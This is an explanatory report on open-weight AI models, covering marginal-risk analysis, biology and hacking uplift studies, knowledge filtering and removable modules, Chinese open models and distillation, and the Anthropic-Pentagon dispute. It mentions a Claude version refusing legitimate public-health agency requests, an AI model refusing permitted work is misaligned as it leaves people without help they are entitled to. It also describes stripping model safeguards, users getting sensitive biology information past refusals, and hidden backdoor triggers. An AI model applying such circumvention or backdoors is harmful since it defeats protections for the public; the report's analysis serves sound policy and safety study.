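2. Work out how large the risk already is without open models.
3. Describe the existing defences.
4. Look for evidence of what open models add.
5. Ask how easily new defences could deal with the addition.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found six of them incomplete. They said the dangers might still be real, but the studies alone had not shown it. Some of the 25 authors worked at Meta and Hugging Face, which publish and host open models, but the framework does not automatically favour openness. They judged the marginal risk low for software that finds security flaws, because attackers had used automated tools for years and defenders could use the new models too. They judged it considerable for fake sexual images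 of real people. People could fine-tune open image models to depict a particular person and run them on a laptop, and such images had already harmed victims.

The low estimate for security flaws depended on defenders keeping better access to the best tools, an assumption that the 2026 dispute over the Chinese model GLM-5.3 called into question. The framework also does not weigh risks against benefits and cannot deal with dangers that nobody has thought of, as its creators acknowledged.

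A bigger difficulty is that the answer changes with the baseline. Suppose that a new open-weight model would enable novices to answer 44% of a set of difficult laboratory questions. The numbers in this table are invented:

| What novices could use instead | Questions they could answer | What the new model adds |
|---|---|---|
| Web search | 10% | 34 points |
| A closed model that usually refuses such questions | 15% | 29 points |
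| The best existing open-weight model | 40% | 4 points |
| A stronger open-weight model released three months later | 50% | Nothing |

A developer could truthfully report any of these comparisons. Comparing a new model with the best existing open-weight model, as OpenAI did, shows whether releasing it would give attackers more capability than they can already download. A government that wants to know whether open models in general have made attacks easier should compare them with web search. A company deciding between publishing a model and selling access to it should compare the open version with the closed one, allowing for the times the closed model's safeguards fail.

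### Many small additions

If each new release raises novices' scores by another 4 percentage points, then after ten releases they can answer 80% of the questions instead of 40%. Yet every developer can say its own model made little difference. This is the most serious objection to judging releases by marginal risk. Wallace and colleagues raised it themselves and recommended considering the total risk as well.

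Judging a release by its marginal risk can mislead even when only two developers are involved. If both have equally dangerous models and each expects the other to publish, each can calculate that its own release will add no risk. Both then publish, and neither has accounted for the danger.

A defender of marginal risk can reply that if an equally capable model is already online, withholding a new one gives up its benefits without preventing harm. Defences may also improve between releases. If companies that sell DNA screen their orders more carefully each year, the risk of an attack need not rise as fast as the models' scores. Kapoor and colleagues included defences in their framework for this reason.

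The first reply works for developers who are catching up, but not for the leading developer, whose release lowers the marginal risk of every similar model that follows. A fixed limit would address this, and OpenAI had one. If gpt-oss had reached High capability, OpenAI would have had a reason to withhold it regardless of what others had released. But the limit applies only to OpenAI, which can change it. Wallace and colleagues expected that even small open models might reach High if progress continued. Once another developer releases a model at that level, OpenAI will have much less reason to keep its limit.

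### Whether AI helps novices with biology

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of AI help in a real laboratory, run during the summer OpenAI released gpt-oss. The researchers recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with very little laboratory experience. Over eight weeks, the participants worked alone on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and leading closed models with the companies' misuse filters switched off, and the other 76 to use only the internet.

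Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed the three central tasks. The AI group did better at growing cells (68.8% succeeded, compared with 55.3%), but this could have been chance. It also had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. Combining all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made people about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62 times. AI probably helped a little, but so few people completed all three central tasks that it could also have made no difference or more than doubled people's chances.

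In hindsight, the trial's result supports OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss, because the altered version was about as good at biology as o3, and closed models of that generation did not enable many novices to finish the work. The trial is weaker evidence about newer models. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a November 2026 reanalysis of the trial's transcripts by Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, found that the models had often given wrong advice and that 2026 models were more accurate. Hong and colleagues had already noticed models recommending the wrong genetic sequences and materials, and participants rated YouTube more helpful than any model. If bad advice was one of the main obstacles, a repeat of the trial with today's models could have a quite different result.

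The other obstacle is tacit knowledge, the practical skill people gain from laboratory work. SecureBio scientists argue that it offers less protection than many experts assume. *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, by Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, argues that the simplest route to biological misuse requires only basic laboratory skills. Yet more than 90% of the people in Hong's trial failed to complete the central tasks. Even basic skills therefore seem hard to learn alone in eight weeks, though an attacker might have more time or a biology degree.

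AI has made a much bigger difference to biology work that people do on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested 57 novices on difficult problems from eight sets, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (plausible range 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts who had no AI on three of the four sets with expert scores. The models often did better alone than when novices used them, so the novices were not getting the most out of them. The study's main weaknesses are that only ten people did all the written and multiple-choice questions, and that good answers do not prove someone could carry out the work.

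Almost 90% of the participants said they had little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards. This suggests that keeping a model closed prevents less misuse than its developer might hope, which matters for the choice of baseline.

*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review that covers both studies, calls the evidence on laboratory work mixed. It also cites a finding that current frontier models can accurately guide a user through recovering a dangerous live virus. The review suggests that people with some university training in biology may gain more from AI than complete novices, because they can ask better questions and spot bad answers. Hong and colleagues looked for this pattern in the cell-growing task and did not find it, but few of their participants had much experience. Trials with biology graduates would provide more evidence about the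 people most likely to succeed.

### Recorded misuse of open and closed models

The clearest recorded harm from open weights is the creation of synthetic images of child sexual abuse. Casper and colleagues report that altered open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making them. Open release has added to this harm, since the developer of a closed image model can at least block such requests.

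The record for text models is less clear. Researchers have found models fine-tuned specifically for malicious tasks, and Hugging Face hosts thousands of models with their safeguards removed. Petropoulos and colleagues counted hundreds of such versions of gpt-oss alone. These figures show how easily people can remove safeguards, but they do not measure how many people used the modified models to hurt anyone. Some scientists need unfiltered models for legitimate work, such as simulating how people behave online.

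Much of what the public knows about hackers' use of AI comes from companies that run closed models. Bengio and colleagues cite these companies' analyses as evidence that criminals and groups linked to governments use AI in real cyberattacks. The analyses can't show whether closed models are more dangerous than open ones, or which kind attackers use more, because no one routinely sees what people do with downloaded models. An attacker who loses an account may switch to an open-weight model and no longer appear in the companies' statistics.

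Several companies added safeguards to their closed models in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. Many of these safeguards are separate programs that check requests and answers. Anyone running a downloaded model can leave these programs out, so protection for an open model has to be part of the weights.

### Removing dangerous knowledge before release

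Teaching a model to refuse requests doesn't remove its knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to prevent a model from acquiring dangerous knowledge. They searched its training data for documents containing at least two terms from a list associated with biological threats. In the strictest version, they removed every such document, about 8% of the total. In a milder version, during the last stage of training, a small AI classifier examined the flagged documents and put back those it judged harmless. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power needed for training.

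The researchers then trained several models with 6.9 billion weights, some on the filtered data and some on the full data. The filtered models knew much less about the dangerous topics and did about as well on other subjects. Most earlier protections had failed within a few hundred steps of further training. The filtered models substantially resisted 10,000 steps of such training on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text. Fine-tuning on unrelated material did not bring the knowledge back either, which matters because honest users can undo other safeguards by accident.

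A model trained on filtered data can still use a fact it never learned if someone supplies a document containing it, and the filtered models answered well when given the relevant passage. O'Brien and colleagues noted that a person who can find the passage could also read it without AI, though a model might still explain it. A second kind of protection prevented this use under some conditions, but no combination of protections withstood every attack they tried. Their tests also measured factual knowledge with multiple-choice questions, and the models were small even for 2025.

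OpenAI's results with gpt-oss were less encouraging. OpenAI had filtered hazardous material out of the training data and roughly halved the text from several biology datasets. Yet gpt-oss did as well on biology tests as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability trained without these cuts. Perhaps the remaining half was enough to learn from. Casper and colleagues concluded that the success of filtering may depend on how it is done, which companies seldom publish in detail. They also doubted that filtering could work for skills whose good and bad uses are closely related, such as defending and attacking computer networks.

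Filtering also takes knowledge away from everyone, including vaccine researchers. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026), a study by the company AE Studio with researchers at Anthropic, presents a method for training one model and removing different subjects from different copies. The method, called GRAM, adds a small module to the model for each sensitive subject. When the model trains on virology papers, the algorithm always adjusts the virology module but adjusts the shared weights only some of the time, so most of the specialised knowledge collects in the module. The developer can later delete the module and leave the rest of the model working.

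They tested this with virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. Deleting a module had nearly the same effect as training a separate model without that subject, while using a fifth of the computation needed to train five separate models. The separation became clearer as the models grew from 50 million to 5 billion weights.

GRAM also worked better than filtering when the data was badly labelled. The researchers scored each model's knowledge of the removed subjects as the fraction of an ordinary model's training needed to reach the same level, so a score of 1 meant that no knowledge had been removed. When they labelled only half the data, the score was 0.85 with filtering and 0.60 with GRAM, probably because the virology module, once it has begun to specialise, also absorbs much of the virology in unlabelled text.

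These results are far from a finished safeguard. Roland and colleagues tried to restore the deleted knowledge with only about half a million tokens of text, roughly a six-hundredth of what O'Brien and colleagues used, and they expected a better-equipped attacker to recover some of it. They did not test frontier models or check whether the separation survives the later training that turns a model into a useful assistant. Anthropic called the results preliminary and said it was not sure it would ever use GRAM in its products. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, was more hopeful. In July 2026 he named the research among promising ways to make open models safer, according to AE Studio's *GRAM momentum edition*.

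GRAM has to be part of a model's training from the start. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) proposes moving hazardous knowledge into removable parts of an existing model, so that its developer could keep the full version and publish one without those parts.

Such methods could make open release much safer, but they would also limit how much it spreads power. The public would get a model without advanced knowledge of virology or cybersecurity, while the developer kept the complete version and chose who else could have it. A hospital might be glad to do without that knowledge, but a small country defending its computer networks would have to ask the developer for it, and an army might already have it.

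## DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi: open-weight models from China

When Chinese military researchers built ChatBIT on Llama, much of China's AI industry was relying on Meta's model too. In October 2022, the US government had restricted sales to China of the most powerful chips for training language models. OpenAI launched ChatGPT a month later, and many of the Chinese companies that hurried to catch up started from Llama's weights or borrowed its design. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025) describes how, three years later, American start-ups were building products on Chinese weights.

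The change became obvious in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, a model that works through a problem step by step before answering. DeepSeek is a Hangzhou start-up that grew out of a hedge fund. R1 was free to adapt, fairly cheap to run and good enough for many jobs. The American chip maker Nvidia then had the largest one-day loss in market value of any company in US stock market history.

Other Chinese companies also released open-weight models. The internet company Alibaba had been developing its Qwen models since 2023, and the start-ups Moonshot AI and Z.ai published the Kimi and GLM models. Baidu, whose chief executive had been one of China's loudest defenders of closed models, began releasing weights in June 2025. That December, 22 releases from five Chinese developers ranked above gpt-oss-120b, the best American open-weight model, on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote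 on which of two answers is better. Developers can game such rankings, but that probably doesn't explain all 22 results.

The releases continued in 2026 with DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and, on 16 July, Kimi K3. K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, according to the investor Tunguz. TechInformed reported that Moonshot first offered K3 as a service and then published the weights under a custom licence.

### Why the companies publish their weights

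A Chinese company that sells access to a closed model has to persuade foreign customers to send it their data. If it publishes the weights, those customers can run the model themselves, and some may later pay for other products. Alibaba has the clearest way to profit because it sells cloud computing. Singapore's national AI programme chose Qwen3 as the basis for its main language model, which may bring Alibaba cloud customers from across Southeast Asia. It is uncertain whether the other developers can earn much this way.

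DeepSeek and Z.ai have no large cloud business, and American export controls make it harder for them to get chips. Publishing the weights lets customers and other hosting companies supply the hardware. The shortage has also influenced the models' design. Many Chinese developers use a "mixture of experts", in which only part of the model works on each fragment of text. Kimi K2, for example, has a trillion weights but uses 32 billion for each fragment.

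Some of the developers also believe in openness. Their researchers argue that a large community of users leads to faster progress, and publishing earns them credibility abroad. OpenAI's researchers said similar things in 2015, but the company later kept its leading models closed. It is hard to know how long the Chinese developers' beliefs would last if openness became expensive.

The Chinese government has encouraged open-source AI since its national AI plan of 2017. It has urged universities to consider open-source contributions alongside publications when they assess researchers. In its diplomacy, it contrasts China's open models with American export controls and closed models. These policies help explain why so many Chinese companies publish weights, but not why DeepSeek's models were so good. DeepSeek seems to have had little or no direct state support before it became famous, and Premier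 Li Qiang invited its founder to a government symposium only after its V3 model had attracted attention. The state probably contributed more by training the engineers.

### Distillation

American officials have offered distillation as another explanation for the quality of Chinese models. A developer sends many questions to a stronger model and trains its own model to reproduce the answers, preferably including the reasoning. This passes on some of the stronger model's ability at a small fraction of the original cost. DeepSeek distilled its own model R1 into smaller versions of Qwen and Llama, and R1's licence allows anyone else to do the same.

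OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' answers to build competing products. In September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, according to The Next Web. Reuters reported in November that a US official had called distillation the main reason China was closing the gap. Chinese officials had reportedly defended distillation as a standard technique in talks that July. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers said it was one factor among several.

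The Chinese reply is correct about distillation, which companies everywhere use on their own models, but it does not address whether anyone broke the American companies' terms. The American claim about distillation's importance is harder to check. Kimi K3 did much worse than leading US models at turning software flaws into working attacks, and The Decoder suggested that distillation might be the reason. This could happen if the public versions of American models refuse to write such attacks, because their answers would then contain little of the skill. But a shortage of chips or suitable training data could have the same effect.

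How much Chinese developers depend on distillation matters for the argument that open models spread power. If they depend on it heavily, they can follow the frontier but will struggle to pass it, and American companies have some influence over how closely they follow. Those companies could close suspicious accounts, hide their models' reasoning, or stop offering their best models to the public, though this last step would also concentrate power further.

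### Who uses Chinese models, and at what price

Researchers can't count everyone who runs a model on a private computer, so they count downloads from Hugging Face and the modified models that people upload there. Chinese developers accounted for 17.1% of downloads between August 2024 and August 2025, slightly more than American developers' 15.8%. In September 2025, Qwen overtook Llama as the most downloaded family of language models, and 63% of that month's new fine-tuned or otherwise derived models were based on Chinese models.

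These numbers are a better measure of what developers are experimenting with than of what the public uses, since a single download may serve a million people or none. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI for the US government, concluded in September 2025 that DeepSeek still trailed American models in adoption but was contributing to a rapid rise in the use of Chinese models worldwide.

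Evidence of business use is mostly anecdotal. Alibaba names HP and AstraZeneca as clients, and Meinhardt and colleagues report that American firms, including large technology companies and prominent start-ups, are widely adopting Chinese open-weight models. In China, at least 72 local government agencies had installed versions of DeepSeek by March 2025.

Low prices are part of these models' appeal. In July 2026 Tunguz calculated that a typical leading open-weight model cost about 15% less to use than OpenAI's GPT-5.2, while DeepSeek V4 Flash cost about 90% less. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) compared the costs of pairs of models on hacking tasks that both always solved. In one pair, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. In another, the older Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50, about 45 times as much as DeepSeek V4-Pro at $0.28. AISI used the developers'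 advertised prices, and other hosts may charge more or less.

These models give a business that wants to leave its supplier more bargaining power. The business can get a model nearly as good as last winter's best closed one, often for much less, and move it from one host to another.

### How far behind the frontier they are

Whether the same models can check the power of a leading AI company depends on how far their capabilities lag behind those of the world's best model. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated that the lag for open-weight models averaged four months between 1 January and 28 May 2026. Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into one score per model. For each day, it took the highest-scoring open-weight model to date, found the latest date when the world's best model was not significantly better, and counted the time since then as the lag.

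The word "significantly" makes the lag look shorter. Epoch AI recalculated every score many times from random samples of the benchmark results, and it counted an open model as having caught up if it scored higher in at least 5% of the samples. Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 in April 2026, below the 153.5 of Google's Gemini 3 Pro from five months earlier, but it could still count as having caught up. If Epoch AI had required the open model to have the higher score, the average lag would have been six months. Even six months may be too short, since open models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, and companies with closed models do not always release their best models.

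AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, puts the lag in hacking skills alone at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. The lower figure comes from 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a website, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well on these as the best closed models of February. The higher figure comes from simulated computer networks. In one, a complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older.

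AISI gave the network results less weight because it had only a few networks, and they lacked the active defenders that a real company might have. It also made no special effort to maximize the open models' performance, so the true lag may be slightly shorter.

Other estimates range more widely. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, by yaroslavvb, puts GLM-5.2 only 3.4 months behind the first closed model to reach the same score on a published index. CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the US frontier, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of six to seven months for GLM-5.3, which by October was the best open-weight model for hacking.

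| Source | Open-weight model | Skills | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | The best on each day, January to May 2026 | General | 4 months, or 6 under the stricter rule |
| Digital Watch, reporting CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | General | About 8 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | General | About 6 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | About 4 months |
| yaroslavvb | GLM-5.2 | General | 3.4 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
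| Epoch AI | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

Much of the disagreement about the lag comes from the choice of model and test. The shortest lags are for the best Chinese model available at the time, so they reflect what a well-informed user could download, which is the right measure for both misuse and the spread of power.

A lag in months is a poor measure of how much the frontier moved in that time. In July 2026 AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 on 41 flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from websites. Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, reported that K3 scored 32.2% and the leading American models averaged 76.2%. The American models, which the testers ran with some safeguards switched off, managed on average to run code of their own choosing in 20 of the 41 cases, while K3 did so in none. K3 did better on network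 attacks, and completed AISI's 32-step attack in one of ten attempts. The American models had improved very quickly that spring, and K3, which was a few months behind, had not yet made the same gains.

### What the lag limits

One of the models behind that jump was Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026 and gave only to selected organisations because it was so good at hacking. If open-weight models take four to seven months to reach its level, they will get there between August and November 2026. Until then, Anthropic and any other company with an equally strong closed model decide who can use that ability. After that, anyone with enough hardware can use it without their permission. But Anthropic's safeguards will then no longer protect the public, because an attacker can use a downloaded open-weight model instead.

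AISI had warned in July that its estimate did not predict whether open models would match the spring's advances, but they apparently did. *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (AISI, 2026) reports that Moonshot's next model, whose weights were released in November, equalled Anthropic's June model on three new simulated networks, though neither completed the hardest one. If the June model was at least as good at hacking as the April preview, the public had access to the preview's level of hacking ability about seven months after Anthropic announced the preview.

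A one-month lag would have left Anthropic very little time to exploit its position, but software companies would have had only until May to repair their products. A two-year lag would have given those companies until April 2028, but Anthropic would have kept its advantage for just as long. Shortening the period of exclusive control also shortens the time to prepare, unless some other measure, such as sharing the model with several trusted parties, reduces that control without reducing the preparation time.

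The lag is also the longest that one company would have exclusive control. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made a similar leap and appeared in the same month as Mythos Preview, so Anthropic had a competitor almost immediately. But a second company does little to reassure people who distrust both companies, or the government that regulates them.

Safeguards may lose their value before the model's owner loses its advantage. An attacker needs only one copy of the weights and some rented computers. To counter a leading company, other parties need enough hardware to use the model on a similar scale, and K3 is far too large for most of them to run. The leading company will also have a stronger model by then, as Anthropic did when Kimi K3.1 Pro matched its June model. Epoch AI found that the average capability gap in early 2026 was about as large as that between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Chinese releases have therefore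 limited how long leading companies control each new ability, but nobody has used them to eliminate those companies' lead.

### DeepSeek in the Chinese military

China's military, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), uses these models. Much of the evidence comes from public tenders, in which the military invites companies to bid for work. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examines more than 9,000 AI-related requests that the PLA published between January 2023 and December 2024. The PLA wanted AI to track ships and submarines, help choose targets, make deepfakes and control more than 80 aircraft at once. Some requests were for DeepSeek's models, so parts of the PLA were interested in the company before R1 made it famous.

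The interest grew after R1. Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, written in late 2025, counts dozens of military procurement documents from the previous six months that specified tools based on DeepSeek. These are a tiny share of the notices on a procurement website that posts around 25,000 a day. A Reuters review in October 2025 found a dozen PLA tenders from that year that mentioned DeepSeek and only one that mentioned Qwen.

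A tender proves that a military office wanted a product and believed DeepSeek would suit it. If the office then awards a contract, it has found a supplier, but the product may still fail or go unused. Probasco and colleagues make the same point about their own collection, and note that many requests had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, which suggests experiments. The records could also understate what the PLA is doing, because it does not publish its secret purchases.

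A senior designer of China's J-15 and J-35 fighter jets said in 2025 that his team was using DeepSeek in aircraft research. Researchers at the PLA's National University of Defense Technology have argued that DeepSeek would help commanders respond to radar and jamming, and that it needs less energy than comparable American models. But researchers at a PLA artillery academy consider R1 too large for small drones, and say that the more compact V3 sometimes proposes dangerous tactics, such as assigning targets too aggressively. Police forces are testing DeepSeek for video surveillance, but mostly use it to draft documents.

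R1's licence permits any use, so DeepSeek could not have used it to keep the PLA away. Keeping the model closed probably would not have worked either, since few Chinese companies could refuse their own government. Llama was different because it was an American model that gave the PLA something Chinese companies could not yet supply. DeepSeek's open weights mainly helped the PLA's contractors, most of which are private firms. One of the largest, Shanxi 100 Trust, sells computers based on Huawei chips, and a firm like that can install DeepSeek without asking its developer.

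Openness may give other countries a small advantage. Their armed forces can download the open model that a Chinese weapon or command system was built on, though not the PLA's fine-tuned version, and search it for weaknesses. Some Chinese military analysts worry about this and have proposed extra security checks.

### Independence, or dependence on another state

A foreign company that runs Qwen on its own computers no longer needs permission from an American supplier or from Alibaba. If it uses Alibaba's service instead, Alibaba holds its data and could cut it off. Many people will choose a hosted service because it is easier. Huawei already sells access to DeepSeek through its cloud business in South Africa and elsewhere in the region. A government that buys the model, the computers and the technical support from the same foreign firm has gained little independence, even if the weights are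 free.

Running the model locally does not remove everything its developer put into it. Chinese law restricts what AI may generate about politics, and developers who want to sell a model in China have to take this into account from the selection of training data onwards. Meinhardt and colleagues report that people can remove the resulting censorship fairly easily, and that many businesses do not care about it. A bank's customer service tool, for example, may never need to mention Tiananmen Square. The problem is greater for schools and newspapers, whose students and readers may not notice what is missing.

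A more worrying possibility is a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only in response to a secret signal. For instance, a model might write safe code for everyone except a particular ministry. There is no verified evidence that any advanced Chinese model contains a backdoor, but this is only partly reassuring because weights are hard to check and the Chinese government can pressure developers. American developers could plant a backdoor too, and outsiders are even less likely to find one in a closed model.

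Ordinary security weaknesses are better documented. In CAISI's 2025 tests, DeepSeek's models were on average 12 times as vulnerable as comparable American models to one type of attack. The newer GLM-5.2 may resist manipulation better than other Chinese open-weight models. But CAISI found that its safeguards still let it help develop cyberattacks and blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than those of American models. A business that hosts a model can add its own protections.

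Dependence on others for new models is the hardest kind to escape. Alibaba already withholds the weights of some of its stronger models, and Epoch AI lists Qwen3-Max and Qwen 3.6 Plus as available only through a service. The Chinese government could also turn against open releases. It has reportedly restricted foreign travel by some DeepSeek executives, and its 2020 campaign against the country's technology companies showed how suddenly it can crack down on an industry it had encouraged. Chinese policymakers are increasingly concerned about the misuse of open models, and a serious accident could lead them to stop releases.

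After a year without a replacement, a model that had been four months behind the frontier would be sixteen months behind. Users would have some alternatives, since the American start-up Thinking Machines released Inkling, a model with 975 billion weights, under the Apache 2.0 licence in July 2026, and Meta and Reflection have also published large models since then. American politicians have also proposed restrictions on Chinese models. Singapore could keep using and improving the system it built on Qwen3 whatever Beijing or Washington decided, but for its next system it would need a developer that was still willing and allowed to publish a new model.

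## Anthropic and the US government: who controls a closed model

Anthropic does not publish the weights of its Claude models, so it can decide who uses them and for what. In early 2026 it used this power to refuse part of what the US military wanted. A few months later the US government barred foreigners from Anthropic's newest models, and the company switched those models off for everyone.

### The demand for "all lawful uses"

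American intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024. From March 2025 they also had Claude Gov, a version for national security work delivered through other companies' platforms. Anthropic's terms for the military were looser than its ordinary ones. They allowed offensive hacking and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but not mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon was content with these terms at first. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it signed an agreement with the company worth up to $200 million. Judge Rita Lin recounts this history in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

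That autumn the two sides began to discuss putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's new AI platform. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to drop every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept the bans on autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, thought Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be terrible. He also argued that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. He offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it disagreed.

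Better models might eventually resolve Amodei's objection about weapons, but they would strengthen his objection about surveillance. The word "lawful" would be no more reassuring, because he was worried about surveillance that the law fails to forbid.

On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, gave Amodei three days to accept. If Anthropic refused, Hegseth would label it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the government and its contractors. Or he might use the Defense Production Act, a law for obtaining goods that national security requires, to compel Anthropic to provide Claude without restrictions. As Lin later observed, these threats are hard to reconcile, because the first implies that Claude is a danger to national security and the second that it is essential.

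Amodei refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave those that depended on it six months. Hegseth announced the supply-chain label and said that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. *Pentagon Labels AI Company Supply Chain Risk* (Liang, 2026) reports that OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon that night. Anthropic gained some public support, with Claude overtaking ChatGPT in mobile downloads for the first time.

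### What Anthropic could still control

Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, justified the label in a four-page memorandum. He warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. He also objected that the company wanted a role in approving operations. He was referring to Anthropic's suggestion in December 2025 that the Pentagon could call it in real time to ask for an exception to its bans. A commander would understandably dislike having to make such a call during a battle.

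Michael also complained about an Anthropic executive who had questioned a contractor about Claude's role in an operation abroad. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) mentions media reports that the operation was the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January. Amodei had told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to that use of Claude.

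Once Anthropic had delivered a Claude Gov model to the Pentagon or a contractor, it could not see the prompts, alter the model or shut it down. The fear of a remote switch-off would have made sense if the Pentagon had used Claude as most customers do, by sending requests to a service that Anthropic controls. The Pentagon and its cloud providers tested every new version before approving it. The bans were contractual promises that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing. By August the government had backed away from its claim about secret access.

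Anthropic therefore could not take back a copy of Claude Gov once it had delivered it, just as a developer cannot take back a released open-weight model. Its remaining influence came from how it trained Claude and from its ability to withhold the next version. Training can matter a good deal. In 2025 an ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, until Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem.

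### Two courts and two laws

Hegseth had used two laws against Anthropic, and the company had to challenge his use of each in a different court. Lin's court in California dealt with section 3252 of the law on military procurement, which concerns the risk that "an adversary" will sabotage or subvert a national security system. Lin temporarily blocked the government's measures in March and gave her final judgment on 27 August.

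Lin found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising its views on AI, denied the company a proper chance to respond, and applied a law about saboteurs without evidence that Anthropic would sabotage anything. The government's own conduct also weakened its case. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth formally approved the label, Michael sent Amodei contract language and wrote that they were "very close here". In April officials were discussing how they might use Anthropic's new model, Mythos. Lin accepted that the Pentagon could choose any supplier it liked, but found that it could not impose sweeping penalties on a company for disagreeing in public.

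Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who had supported the government in the other case, thought Lin gave too little weight to the military's need for certainty. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) accepted that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objected to a supplier of essential AI reserving control over lawful military uses. That objection is a fair reason for the Pentagon to end a contract, but a much weaker reason to stop a maker of army boots from using Claude for its accounts, as Hegseth's announcement would have done.

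The other law is the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, and challenges to it go directly to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. In April the judges declined to suspend the label while they considered the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, they did not want to manage the military's supply of AI during an active conflict in order to spare one company a financial loss. On 25 September they ruled two to one for the Pentagon.

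The outcome depended largely on how the court read the word "manipulate". The 2018 law covers the risk that any person will manipulate a product to deny its function. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, held that this requires no bad motive. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) explains that he took "manipulate" to mean skilfully controlling something, and "deny" to mean declining to allow it. Any supplier that openly limits what its product will do could fit that description. CCIA is a trade association that supported Anthropic in court, but its worry about this seems justified. Judge Karen Henderson raised it in her dissent, writing that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk becoming a national security threat itself.

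The majority had a better answer to Anthropic's point that it could not switch Claude off. It said that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour every time it trains a new version, and that the Pentagon cannot go on using models "trapped in amber". Because AI improves so quickly, a developer has power over its customers even if it has no access to the copies they already have. This is also true of developers that publish their weights, but their customers can train the old model further themselves or have someone else do it.

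The two judgments are legally compatible, because the D.C. Circuit did not dispute Lin's reading of section 3252 but said that the 2018 law was broader. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary almost unchecked power over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). A bipartisan group of 17 former officials backed the request (Vincent, *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision*, 2026). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thought a rehearing likely because the court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The case was still open in mid-November. Unless a court overturns the ruling, the Pentagon can exclude a company for insisting on limits, provided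 it uses the 2018 law.

### How the Pentagon replaced Claude

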